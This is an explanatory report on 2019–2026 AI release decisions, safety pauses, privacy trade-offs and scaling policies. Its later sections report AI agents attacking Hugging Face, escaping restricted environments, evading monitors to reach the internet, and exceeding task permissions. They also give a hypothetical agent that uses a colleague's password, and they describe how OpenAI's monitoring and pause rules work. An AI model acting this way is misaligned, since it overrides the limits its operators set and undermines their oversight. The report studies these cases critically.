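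The fine took much longer. In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million penalty because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data "without having an adequate legal basis", as quoted in ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. The judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026), which heard OpenAI's challenge, lists the other charges, including failing to report the leak to the authority, explaining too little to users and having no system to check their ages. OpenAI complained that the fine was nearly twenty times its Italian revenue for the period.

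The court suspended the fine in March 2025. On 18 March 2026 it annulled both the fine and an order to run a public information campaign. According to PPC Land, the decision was based almost entirely on a procedural point. Under the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, the lead regulator is the authority in the country where a company has its main European base. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary in 2024, and the court decided that the Garante had lost its jurisdiction, according to Rijo's *Italian court annuls €15M OpenAI GDPR fine on jurisdictional grounds*.

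The annulment therefore leaves largely open whether OpenAI broke the law when it trained ChatGPT. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) sums up the record of European penalties in its subtitle, "One Fine, Zero Survivors". In this case a temporary block led to changes within a month, while three years of legal proceedings ended without a penalty. The block was a blunt measure, but a developer that expects only a possible fine years later has little reason to solve privacy problems before release.

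### Meta pauses its training in Europe

In March 2024, Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission that it planned to train its models on public posts by adults in Europe. The Austrian privacy group noyb filed 11 complaints, and the commission also raised concerns. Meta paused the plan in June and began training about eleven months later, on 27 May 2025.

The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) lists the protections Europeans gained. Meta notified all its users, made the objection form easier to use and kept it open for more than a year. It also gave people more time to make their old posts private before training began, and agreed to filter the data, remove identifying details and screen the model's answers. According to The Hacker News (2025), Meta also excluded from training private messages between friends and family, as well as data from users under 18.

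Meta called the pause a step backwards that would delay "bringing the benefits of AI to people in Europe", in a statement quoted by Security Affairs' *Meta will use public EU user data to train its AI models*. The pause seems to have done less harm than that suggests. DecisionMarketing's *Meta restarts Europe AI data grab after opt-out U-turn* reports that Meta's assistant reached the EU in March 2025, two months before the training resumed, so Meta could offer it there without training on Europeans' posts. Users did miss whatever the models would have learned from those posts about European languages and cultures, but nobody has published a measure of that loss.

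These protections were much more useful because they came before training, when people could keep their posts out of the model by objecting. Objecting now can keep posts out of later models, but Meta has no proven way to remove them from this one. Meta still did not have to ask for permission, and it treated anyone who overlooked the notice as willing.

### Microsoft withdraws Recall

Microsoft announced Recall, its screenshot search for Windows, on 20 May 2024 and planned to turn it on by default. Researchers who tried an early version found that it stored its record of everything the user did as plain text. Ars Technica's *Microsoft is reworking Recall after researchers point out its security problems* (2024) described that record as "trivially easy to steal". TechSpot adds that early versions often captured passwords, private messages and financial details.

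On 7 June, Microsoft announced that it would encrypt the record, as well as make Recall optional and add the identity check. It then withdrew the feature for more work. Jackson (2025), in *Microsoft Rolls Recall Feature Out to General Public After Privacy Backlash*, dates the general release to 25 April 2025, about ten months later than Microsoft had first planned. People in the EU had to wait longer.

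In the meantime, users lacked a convenience but could still find their files in the usual way. GB News' *Microsoft will revive 'privacy nightmare' AI screenshot tool Recall* reports that Microsoft claimed Recall could cut the time needed to find a PowerPoint file by up to 70%. If the company had released the first version and encrypted it later, thieves could have copied months of some users' activity before the update.

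The delay did not solve every privacy problem. ChannelNews' *Microsoft To Relaunch Controversial ‘Recall’ AI Feature* reports critics' complaint that Recall can still record disappearing messages from people who never agreed to it. Making the feature optional protects its users, but it does not protect the people who message them.

| | What stopped | For how long | Protection gained | What people went without |
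|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | Use of a released product | About 4 weeks | A right to refuse training on personal data | The chatbot |
| Meta in the EU | Training | About 11 months | Notices, a year to object, filtering | Models that knew more about Europe |
| Recall | Release | About 10 months | Encryption, identity checks, off by default | A faster way to search their computers |

Recall is the clearest success of the three because Microsoft changed the design before the feature collected data from the public. OpenAI had already trained its models and served Italians for four months when the Garante imposed its block, so the block could change only what the company did next. All three companies acted under outside pressure, and none of the delays lasted a year.

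### Safety teams need records that privacy would erase

Privacy also conflicts with other safety work. A developer that wants to catch fraudsters or people seeking help with a weapon has to examine conversations, and it may have to keep them for weeks to recognise a pattern. The best way to protect their privacy is to delete the conversations immediately or encrypt them so that the developer can't read them. OpenAI's summaries of safety-related context improved ChatGPT's answers to people at risk of suicide, but they are also a record of what those people said in crisis.

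Innocent people bear most of the loss of privacy. Suppose, hypothetically, that 10,000 of a billion conversations involve serious misuse, and that an automated detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one innocent conversation in a thousand. It would flag 9,000 harmful conversations and about a million innocent ones. If the company kept everything the detector flagged, more than 99% would be harmless, and much of that would be sensitive, because people who write about drugs, violence or suicide are the most likely to be flagged.

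Companies' rules reflect this conflict. Under terms announced in August 2025, Anthropic keeps conversations for up to five years if users let it train on them and normally for 30 days if they don't. It can keep conversations for up to two years if its systems flag them as breaking its rules. OpenAI normally erased deleted ChatGPT conversations within 30 days, with exceptions for security and legal duties. Companies can't guarantee deletion, since a court can order them to keep data. In 2025 an American court ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations that users had deleted, because they might be evidence in a copyright suit by The New York Times.

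Privacy and record-keeping conflict much less in a developer's own tests. Records of what agents do in those tests contain little private customer information, and investigators relied on these records to reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face. Developers can keep them in full and still strictly protect the privacy of their customers' conversations.

### What Clio gives up

Anthropic built Clio to learn from conversations without having staff read them. One AI model summarises what each user asked for and leaves out identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries and discards groups that are too small. A second model describes each remaining group, and a third checks the description for private information. *Clio* (2024) compares the result to Google Trends, which shows what people search for without showing who searched.

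Clio works well for questions such as how many people use Claude for medical advice, or whether many accounts are sending suspiciously similar requests. It is badly suited to finding one dangerous person. If it drops every group with fewer than 50 conversations, for example, it will drop the only user who asks how to spread a disease. Anthropic still needs systems that examine individual conversations to catch that user. Clio therefore reduces how much Anthropic's staff must read, but the company must still collect conversations and keep them for a time.

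Clio's privacy also rests on several imperfect filters, with no mathematical guarantee. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested a copy of the system on invented medical conversations. It found that an outsider who knew a little about a person and could add conversations to the system could often get that person's illness into the published summaries. The automatic privacy check missed major leaks.

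Anthropic acknowledged the risk and told the researchers that it was considering better filters and tighter access. In August 2026 it described a pilot that let outside researchers use the system, now called Anthropic Insights, and published some of the summaries. It had also commissioned an independent audit, whose testers could not identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider outsiders who plant conversations, and that wider access gives more people a reason to try. They did not test their attack on the live system, where planting enough conversations among millions may be impractical. They mention other systems with formal privacy guarantees, but such guarantees hide the effect of any one conversation, which would make rare misuse even harder to see.

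### Which protections have to come first?

A protection has to be in place before any step it cannot undo, which is often earlier than release. For personal data in a model, that step is training. Before a training run begins, developers should decide what to leave out, tell the people whose data they plan to use, and give them time to object, as Meta eventually did. If developers want to train on medical records or private messages, they should either use differential privacy and accept a weaker model, or not use the data.

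A feature that gathers new data needs its privacy protections in place before the first user turns it on. Examples include Recall's encryption and limits on what an agent may send out of a mailbox. The same is true of limits on how long a company keeps conversations, because thieves and courts can get only data that still exists. Summaries from a system like Clio need testing against determined attackers before publication because readers can copy them.

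Other measures can follow a release. A company can improve its notices, ask before saving a memory, add a filter against a newly discovered attack or shorten the time it keeps data. Each of these helps as soon as it is added, and the company may need to see how people use the product before it can design them well. Their absence is a poor reason to delay a chatbot that stores little and cannot send anything to anyone, but an agent that can read a person's mail and write to strangers needs far more of its protection in place at release.

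## How did developers balance speed and safety up to early 2026?

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, and OpenAI publicly hesitated to do it as early as 2019. That February it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on text from 8 million web pages, but published only a much smaller version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people might use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with fake or abusive posts, or produce spam and phishing messages, which trick people into giving away passwords.

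Seven people wrote the post, including Amodei, Brundage and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. They called the decision an experiment and were "not sure that it is the right decision today". They knew that other researchers could build the same thing, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give people time to discuss the consequences.

In May OpenAI settled on a staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time while outside researchers studied the largest. Cornell University surveyed people on how credible they found the text:

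| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | None published |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The small difference between the last two scores made OpenAI more willing to publish the full model. But the comparison was only with a version that was already public. When a developer judges each release against the previous one, changes that each look small can add up to a large one.

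Other findings were less reassuring. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for their cause. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but OpenAI thought a detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate in real use. If one post in a thousand were machine-written, a detector that was right 95% of the time about both human and machine posts would flag about 50 human posts for every machine-written one it caught, compared with one at 99.9% accuracy.

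OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model anyway, having seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". That lack of evidence was only a weak sign that its fears had been wrong, since the public had only had the smaller versions until then. OpenAI also could not watch what people did with copies on their own computers, and it admitted that it could not know of every threat. Waiting longer would have protected little, which was a better reason to publish. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip maker Nvidia had trained a model more than five times as large.

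According to MIT Technology Review, some AI researchers thought holding GPT-2 back was a smart precaution, and others dismissed it as a publicity stunt. The delay allowed nine months of research and caused little disruption, since few people needed the model for anything urgent. A staged release depends on keeping the unreleased weights secure. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service in 2022 and planned to publish the weights later, but somebody leaked them after 12 days.

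### The chatbot Google kept back

Google could have released a chatbot before OpenAI did. Its researchers had published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017. Google had also built LaMDA, a conversational model that one of its engineers famously claimed was sentient. In August 2022 it began letting consumers try a limited version of LaMDA but did not release the full model.

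Google's leaders later said they had thought the chatbot wasn't good enough. NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too* quotes the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying that it "still had a lot of issues" and that releasing it would have been risky. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, said in *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025) that the company was "too scared to bring it to people" because chatbots say dumb things. He also said that Google had not taken the technology seriously enough and had spent too little on computing power, so fear was only part of the explanation.

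Employees gave more commercial reasons in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023). A chatbot that gives one answer leaves less room for advertisements than a page of links, and Google might be liable if the answer is harmful or plagiarised. Some were frustrated because they thought the company held products back for fear of bad publicity. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team until the company fired her, thought Google had lacked a strong enough business reason to risk its reputation.

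Releasing an AI system could damage a company's reputation. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of its release, after people got it to praise Hitler. Meta withdrew Galactica, a tool for summarising science, after three days in November 2022. Meta had also released a cautious chatbot called BlenderBot, which changed the subject if someone asked about religion. Few people liked it, and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said it was boring "because it was made safe".

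OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and more than a million people used it within five days. It made mistakes, but the public forgave them. A Google executive at first urged caution, according to Gizmodo. But in December the company's leaders declared a "code red", and they soon proposed a "green lane" to shorten safety reviews. Google announced Bard, a chatbot built on LaMDA, on 6 February 2023 (Fortune, 2023).

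Most of what is known about events inside Google over those months comes from a Bloomberg investigation, published in Insurance Journal as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). It drew on internal documents and 18 current and former workers. Google scored products on their readiness for release. Jen Gennai, who led its AI governance, told her team in December that products still had to score 100% on child safety, but that 80% or 85% might be enough on fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, instead of 99%.

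Employees who tried Bard before its launch found that its advice on landing a plane would lead to a crash and its advice on scuba diving could kill. One wrote to colleagues, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people saw the message. Members of Gennai's team warned in a risk review that Bard might do harm and should not launch yet. Bloomberg's sources said she overruled them. Google opened Bard to the public in March as an "experiment".

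Gennai replied that the decision wasn't hers alone. She had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers. Some employees thought Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

ChatGPT may not have changed the date of Google's chatbot launch by much. Pichai said that Google would probably have launched a few months later anyway, and the engineer who thought LaMDA was sentient said the company had planned a full release by the end of 2022. There is stronger evidence that ChatGPT changed the standard Bard had to meet and weakened the people who could say no to a release. Google workers responsible for ethics told Bloomberg that managers had instructed them not to get in the way of new AI tools.

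Google's caution hurt the company. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, did not think ChatGPT's technology was necessarily better than Google's, but OpenAI had gained an advantage from two years of users rating its models' answers. Google also lost researchers who wanted to release what they built. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, left to found Character.AI, where engagement rose by more than 30% the first time he applied users' feedback.

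### From six months of testing to a few days

While Google was hurrying to catch up with ChatGPT, OpenAI was holding back a stronger model, GPT-4, which it finished training in August 2022 and launched in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says the company brought in more than 50 outside experts, in fields from cybersecurity to nuclear risk, to look for dangers. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and concluded that it probably could not yet.

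OpenAI used what the experts found to retrain the model. The launched version was 82% less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to answer requests for forbidden content. It also scored 19 percentage points higher on OpenAI's test of how well models avoid false statements about the world, partly because the company had trained it on data from ChatGPT. Releasing the weaker model therefore helped make the stronger one more reliable, as defenders of iterative deployment would expect.

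According to the report, OpenAI also delayed GPT-4 because it worried that the launch would start a race in which developers lowered their safety standards. It asked forecasters with good track records how to reduce that risk, and they predicted that waiting another six months and publicising the launch less would both help. OpenAI did not wait the extra six months. Eight days after the launch, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every laboratory for a six-month pause.

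By then OpenAI had already started a race by releasing ChatGPT while it was holding back GPT-4. Some of the public had also been using GPT-4 for weeks through the new chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, as Microsoft confirmed when GPT-4 launched.

In *Our approach to AI safety* (April 2023), OpenAI wrote that it might sometimes need more than six months to make a system safe. It called for effective governance worldwide "so no one cuts corners to get ahead".

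In 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside groups just days to test its newest models. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025), who said the tests had become less thorough because the company wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI (The Decoder, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*).

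One complaint was that OpenAI had promised to check whether people could fine-tune its models to help make biological weapons, but had done so only with older, weaker models. Another was that it sometimes tested a "checkpoint", an unfinished version of a model, and then released a later version.

OpenAI answered that it had automated much of the testing and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the models it released. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. No rule required the fine-tuning tests. OpenAI said it followed best practice and published its methods.

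Comparing six months with a few days exaggerates the change. The six months for GPT-4 included retraining the model and building safeguards, many of which OpenAI could reuse, and a computer can run a thousand existing tests overnight. But automation doesn't help much with finding dangers that nobody has written a test for. Outside testers also need time to learn how to get the best performance out of a new model, and without that time, the model may look less dangerous than it is. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as saying that it had tested o3, one of the models in question, in "a relatively short time" and with simple supporting software, and that it expected the model could do better with more effort.

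### A fifth of the computing power

OpenAI had also promised resources for research on more distant dangers. In July 2023 it set up a team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, a problem it called superalignment. It gave the team four years and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then.

The words "to date" made the promise smaller than it sounds. If OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold over the four years, a fifth of the original amount would be only 2% of the final total. The commitment was still large by the standards of safety research. Outsiders could in principle have checked whether OpenAI kept it, but the company did not publish a schedule for handing over the computing power or a way to measure how much the team had received.

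The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining researchers to other groups. Leike said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders over safety. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power for its work. Fortune reported the same month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received close to its 20% and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests. Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do.

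Leike then joined Anthropic to continue similar research. His account is one side of an internal dispute, but he was well placed to know what his team received. The episode also shows why a promise of resources is easily broken when the same managers must decide each month whether a safety experiment or a product gets the chips.

### A company that planned to release nothing

In June 2024, Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The company planned to release no product until it had built a safe superintelligent system. The founders argued that this would protect their work from short-term commercial pressure.

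Safe Superintelligence planned to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead. It would do research, pretrain models and use them internally, but withhold general release. The public would therefore get no benefit from the company's work along the way, and outsiders would have little chance to find faults in that work. A company without products can still have a laboratory accident, and it still needs investors, who may lose patience. The company had raised about $3 billion by late 2025 without selling anything.

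Sutskever had partly changed his mind by November 2025, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he now placed "more importance on AI being deployed incrementally and in advance". One reason was that superintelligence might take a long time to build. He also thought people cannot properly imagine very powerful AI, so developers have to show it to them before governments and other companies will take it seriously. He still saw an advantage in staying out of the daily competition for customers, but he said even a company heading straight for superintelligence would release it gradually.

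His second reason was that he wanted people to see powerful AI so that they would prepare for it. A developer could partly achieve this with demonstrations or a limited release. OpenAI usually makes a different argument, that release exposes faults.

### Putting the conditions in writing

Other companies tried to decide in advance what would make them stop. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels modelled on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each level required stronger security and safeguards than the one below. If its models became more capable faster than it could put those protections in place, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models", a pledge that covered training as well as release.

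OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework. Under the framework, OpenAI would rate each model's danger as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the ability to act autonomously. OpenAI could release a model only if it was rated "medium" or below after safeguards. It could keep developing a model rated "high", but not one rated "critical".

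Written conditions like these have an advantage over a general promise to be careful, because staff can cite them in an argument with a manager and outsiders can notice when a company breaks or changes them. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had reached the next danger level, so it launched the model with the stronger protections its written conditions required at that level. But eight days before the launch, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard so that the company no longer had to protect the model's weights against sophisticated insiders.

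The companies could rewrite the conditions at any time, and competition gave them a reason to. OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, a few days after the report about its shortened tests. It wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, publicly admit the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall danger. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than its rival's.

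In October 2024, Anthropic added a footnote saying that it might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a capability threshold without them. OpenAI also adopted a similar clause. The reasoning is that one company prevents little harm by withholding a dangerous ability that is already available elsewhere. But two companies with such clauses could lower their standards in turn, each staying slightly more careful than the least careful developer and adding only a little danger at a time.

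OpenAI also removed persuasion from the list of dangers that could block a release. Goldman and Kahn (2025) wrote in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI planned to deal with them through its rules for users and by investigating misuse. Six years earlier, it had held back GPT-2 mainly because it feared fake news and fake social media posts.

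### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic issued a new version of its policy that dropped the promise to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind. Semafor, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), reported that the company would no longer hold back if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic would instead publish a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models. It also separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

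Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if careful companies paused while others went on, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful companies would lose the ability to do research on the most advanced models. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that stopping would not help anyone.

The company also had practical reasons. It had expected tests to show clearly whether a model was dangerous, but the results often fell into what it called a "zone of ambiguity", worrying enough to take seriously but too uncertain to persuade anyone else to act. It had hoped governments would turn such policies into law, but they had become more interested in growth and competition. It also thought a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements, such as protecting its models' weights against the best-funded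 government hackers.

Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told Time that the change was more evidence that society was unprepared for catastrophic risks from AI. He thought it showed that methods for measuring and reducing the danger were not keeping up with capabilities. He also worried that, without fixed triggers, the danger could rise gradually without any single moment when someone had to sound an alarm.

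A harder objection for Anthropic is that a pledge to pause matters most when rivals are close behind. A company with a long lead risks little by waiting, so it hardly needs a rule to make it wait. Anthropic removed the pledge for close races, where it would have constrained the company most.

Anthropic can reply that keeping a promise on paper does no good if the company expects to break it, and that governments are better off knowing they cannot rely on it. This is a fair defence of announcing the change openly. It also concedes much of what critics of voluntary promises had said since 2023, because Anthropic had bound itself more tightly than any other leading developer and had concluded that it could not do so alone. The new policy still allowed Anthropic to delay a model, as it did later in 2026, but outsiders could no longer point to a fixed condition that would require it to stop.

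## What did developers hold back in 2026, and what did it cost them?

Anthropic was already holding back a model, Mythos, when it dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026. Amodei later wrote on X that the company had held Mythos back from February to June, according to Tech Trenches, a blog by a programmer who is critical of Anthropic. Selected organisations could use the model from April. In June Amodei called Mythos perhaps the best example of the danger AI now poses to banks, critical infrastructure and national security.

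Other holds followed at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Some affected reinforcement learning, a form of later training in which a model receives a reward when it succeeds at a task.

| When in 2026 | Developer | What stopped | For how long | Stated reason | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | General release of Mythos | About four months | Hacking ability | Limited release from April |
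| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, but longer for the largest run | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability | Smaller training runs and tests |
| From September | OpenAI | General release of GPT-6 Astra's full hacking abilities | Open-ended | "Critical" hacking ability | Release of a version that refuses advanced hacking requests |
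| Mentioned 15 September | Meta | Launch of a Muse model | Unclear | Safety and security | Meta's existing AI products |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | An agent reached the internet | Tests of whether agents could break out |
| From 28 September | OpenAI | General release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended | Unauthorised behaviour | Sale of GPT-6 Astra |
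| November to January | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Security of the weights, and alignment | Smaller-scale research |
| Announced 30 November | Anthropic | General release of some frontier models | Until safeguards against misuse improve | Misuse | Other releases |
| Announced 30 November | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model for capability research | 14 days | To limit recursive self-improvement | Safety research and other internal use |

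No developer stopped research altogether, and only one of these holds delayed pretraining. Holding back releases left finished models inside the laboratories, where this year's break-ins began. OpenAI's training pauses addressed the danger of break-ins more directly.

Some delays were forced on developers. For example, US officials made OpenAI restrict its release of GPT-5.6. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own detriment, but at other times is forced to act by pressures that are not obvious.

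Meta's delay is especially hard to assess. Its CEO, Mark Zuckerberg, cited the delay while implying that the industry did not need a general slowdown, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

### Two pauses at OpenAI

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In response, OpenAI stopped research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Staff then reviewed the affected work piece by piece, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Some resumed under new controls, but some needed further changes first.

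OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It delayed its largest planned run for longer while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs, and lifted that hold on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). During that hold, on 7 August, it decided that an upcoming model called Astra might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability. Many Astra experiments then had to wait until staff could move them to more secure computers, with safety and alignment experiments going first.

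The company used the time partly to extend its monitoring, which had not covered every run that used tools. Under the new system, small detectors inspect a model's internal activity for every piece of text it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If an alert suggests that a model has broken out of its permitted environment, staff are supposed to pause the run unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

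In September an agent escaped. If the training run continued for two more hours, as California's complaint alleges, the company broke its own rule the first time it mattered.

OpenAI then paused again, for 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company had teams of AI agents attack its research systems. The agents escaped their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they had exploited and restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October.

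The exercise also benefited people outside the company. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI found that attackers could use a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data-compression program, to run their own code on other people's systems. Brotli's developers had fixed the mistake in February, before anyone knew it was dangerous, but did not release a new version until OpenAI told them about the danger.

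It is less clear that the second pause made OpenAI's own systems safe. The company said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, so routes that take more effort may remain. In a separate review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found a weakness that agents could have used to take hundreds of unmonitored actions. OpenAI told them it had since repaired every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but when The Straits Times reported this in late October, the two groups had not verified the repairs.

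### The model OpenAI restricted and the one it shelved

OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached the critical level, and two days later began releasing it as GPT-6 Astra. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use its full abilities. OpenAI's original 2023 rules would have barred it from developing such a model further unless safeguards reduced the danger to a lower level. By August the company was rewriting those rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

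OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but announced on 28 September that it would not. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the company acted on concerns raised by its own researchers. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that improvement against unauthorised behaviour.

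Persistence makes an agent both more useful and more dangerous because a persistent agent keeps looking for ways past obstacles. If a manager asks an agent to book a meeting room and the calendar is locked, a less persistent agent gives up and reports the problem, while a more persistent one might find a colleague's password and use it. Only the second agent gets the room, but the manager never gave it permission to use the password.

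GPT-6.1 Astra fell short of OpenAI's standards for staying within its task and permissions and for reporting back to the user. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford said OpenAI had not publicly explained what it meant by these terms. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, said the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Outsiders therefore could not tell how strict OpenAI's standards were or how far the model fell short of them.

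Even so, OpenAI's decision to keep GPT-6.1 Astra from the public is an improvement on April 2025, when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o despite its expert testers' unease. This time, OpenAI found a fault through its own tests before it could harm users.

Barez warned against simply training the model until it passes the tests it failed, since this may leave the underlying problem in place. He wants evidence that any improvement holds in other situations. Baronchelli's research shows that testing agents one at a time cannot always predict how a group will behave. The attack on Hugging Face suggests that an agent that rarely exceeds its permissions alone might do so more often among hundreds of others.

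Baronchelli compared releasing the model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and found it strange that anyone would debate the decision to delay it. But OpenAI decided for itself which tests the model had to pass, and Barez thinks such choices need independent oversight. The delay also cost OpenAI fairly little, because it could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, its main product, and lost only the sales that an improved version might have brought.

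### What Anthropic changed

In August Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Product engineers build the features customers use, so moving them mainly slows improvements to existing products. The transfers Amodei announced on 30 November affected future models more directly. According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, Anthropic had moved dozens of people from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running trained models) to security, alignment and monitoring. It was moving more than 100 others to the same kinds of work.

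Those staff have a lot of work to do. Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. That took a lot of work, but the count doesn't indicate how serious the problems were or how many remain. The company has also set up restricted computing clusters to make its most sensitive weights harder to steal, replaced some outside software with its own, and begun reviewing its training data to improve alignment.

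Anthropic postponed pretraining mainly to make time for this work. Amodei writes that the next generation of models required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He says no incident prompted the decision. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*.

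The 14-day wait bars a new model from capability research but not from security or alignment work, and the two kinds of work will sometimes be hard to separate. For example, if engineers use a new model to speed up the software that runs training, safety experiments finish sooner, but so does the training of the next model. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic draws this line itself and has not promised to publish a log of how it uses the model. The essay suggests that an outside evaluator could judge the line, but Amodei does not say that anyone will check whether Anthropic observes the 14-day wait.

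News reports differ on which releases Anthropic has put on hold. Scripps News wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models, which seems to mean all of them. Business Today wrote that Anthropic was holding back only some frontier models until it has better systems for detecting and preventing misuse, and Entrepreneur also referred to "some model launches".

The narrower version is almost certainly right, because Anthropic released updated versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November. None of these reports names the models on hold. The hold covers only general release, so Anthropic can still use the models internally or offer them to selected customers.

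### How much did the delays cost?

Amodei's most specific claim, quoted by Tech Trenches, is that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back for four months. This is plausible, because if a company is five months ahead and waits four, its rivals have nearly caught up by the time most customers can buy the model. But Anthropic did not lose the whole lead, since selected organisations had the model from April and its own researchers could use it throughout.

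The best evidence that the delay in pretraining had a cost is the prospectus Anthropic published in October before selling shares to the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that the company warned investors that safety measures might slow its progress against competitors and reduce its revenue growth. Because investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, companies have to be accurate, but they also list almost everything that could go wrong. The warning therefore shows that a loss is possible, but not its likely size.

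Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. But Anthropic will not lose that much, because its smaller-scale research continues. Amodei says in a note to the essay that this research will make up for part of the delay but not all of it, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The AI Futures Project estimates a loss of two or three days, which suggests that the research could make up for most of the delay.

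OpenAI also wrote in August that securing its research systems had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its new monitors add roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models they watch. Unlike a pause, this expense continues for as long as the monitoring does. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost".

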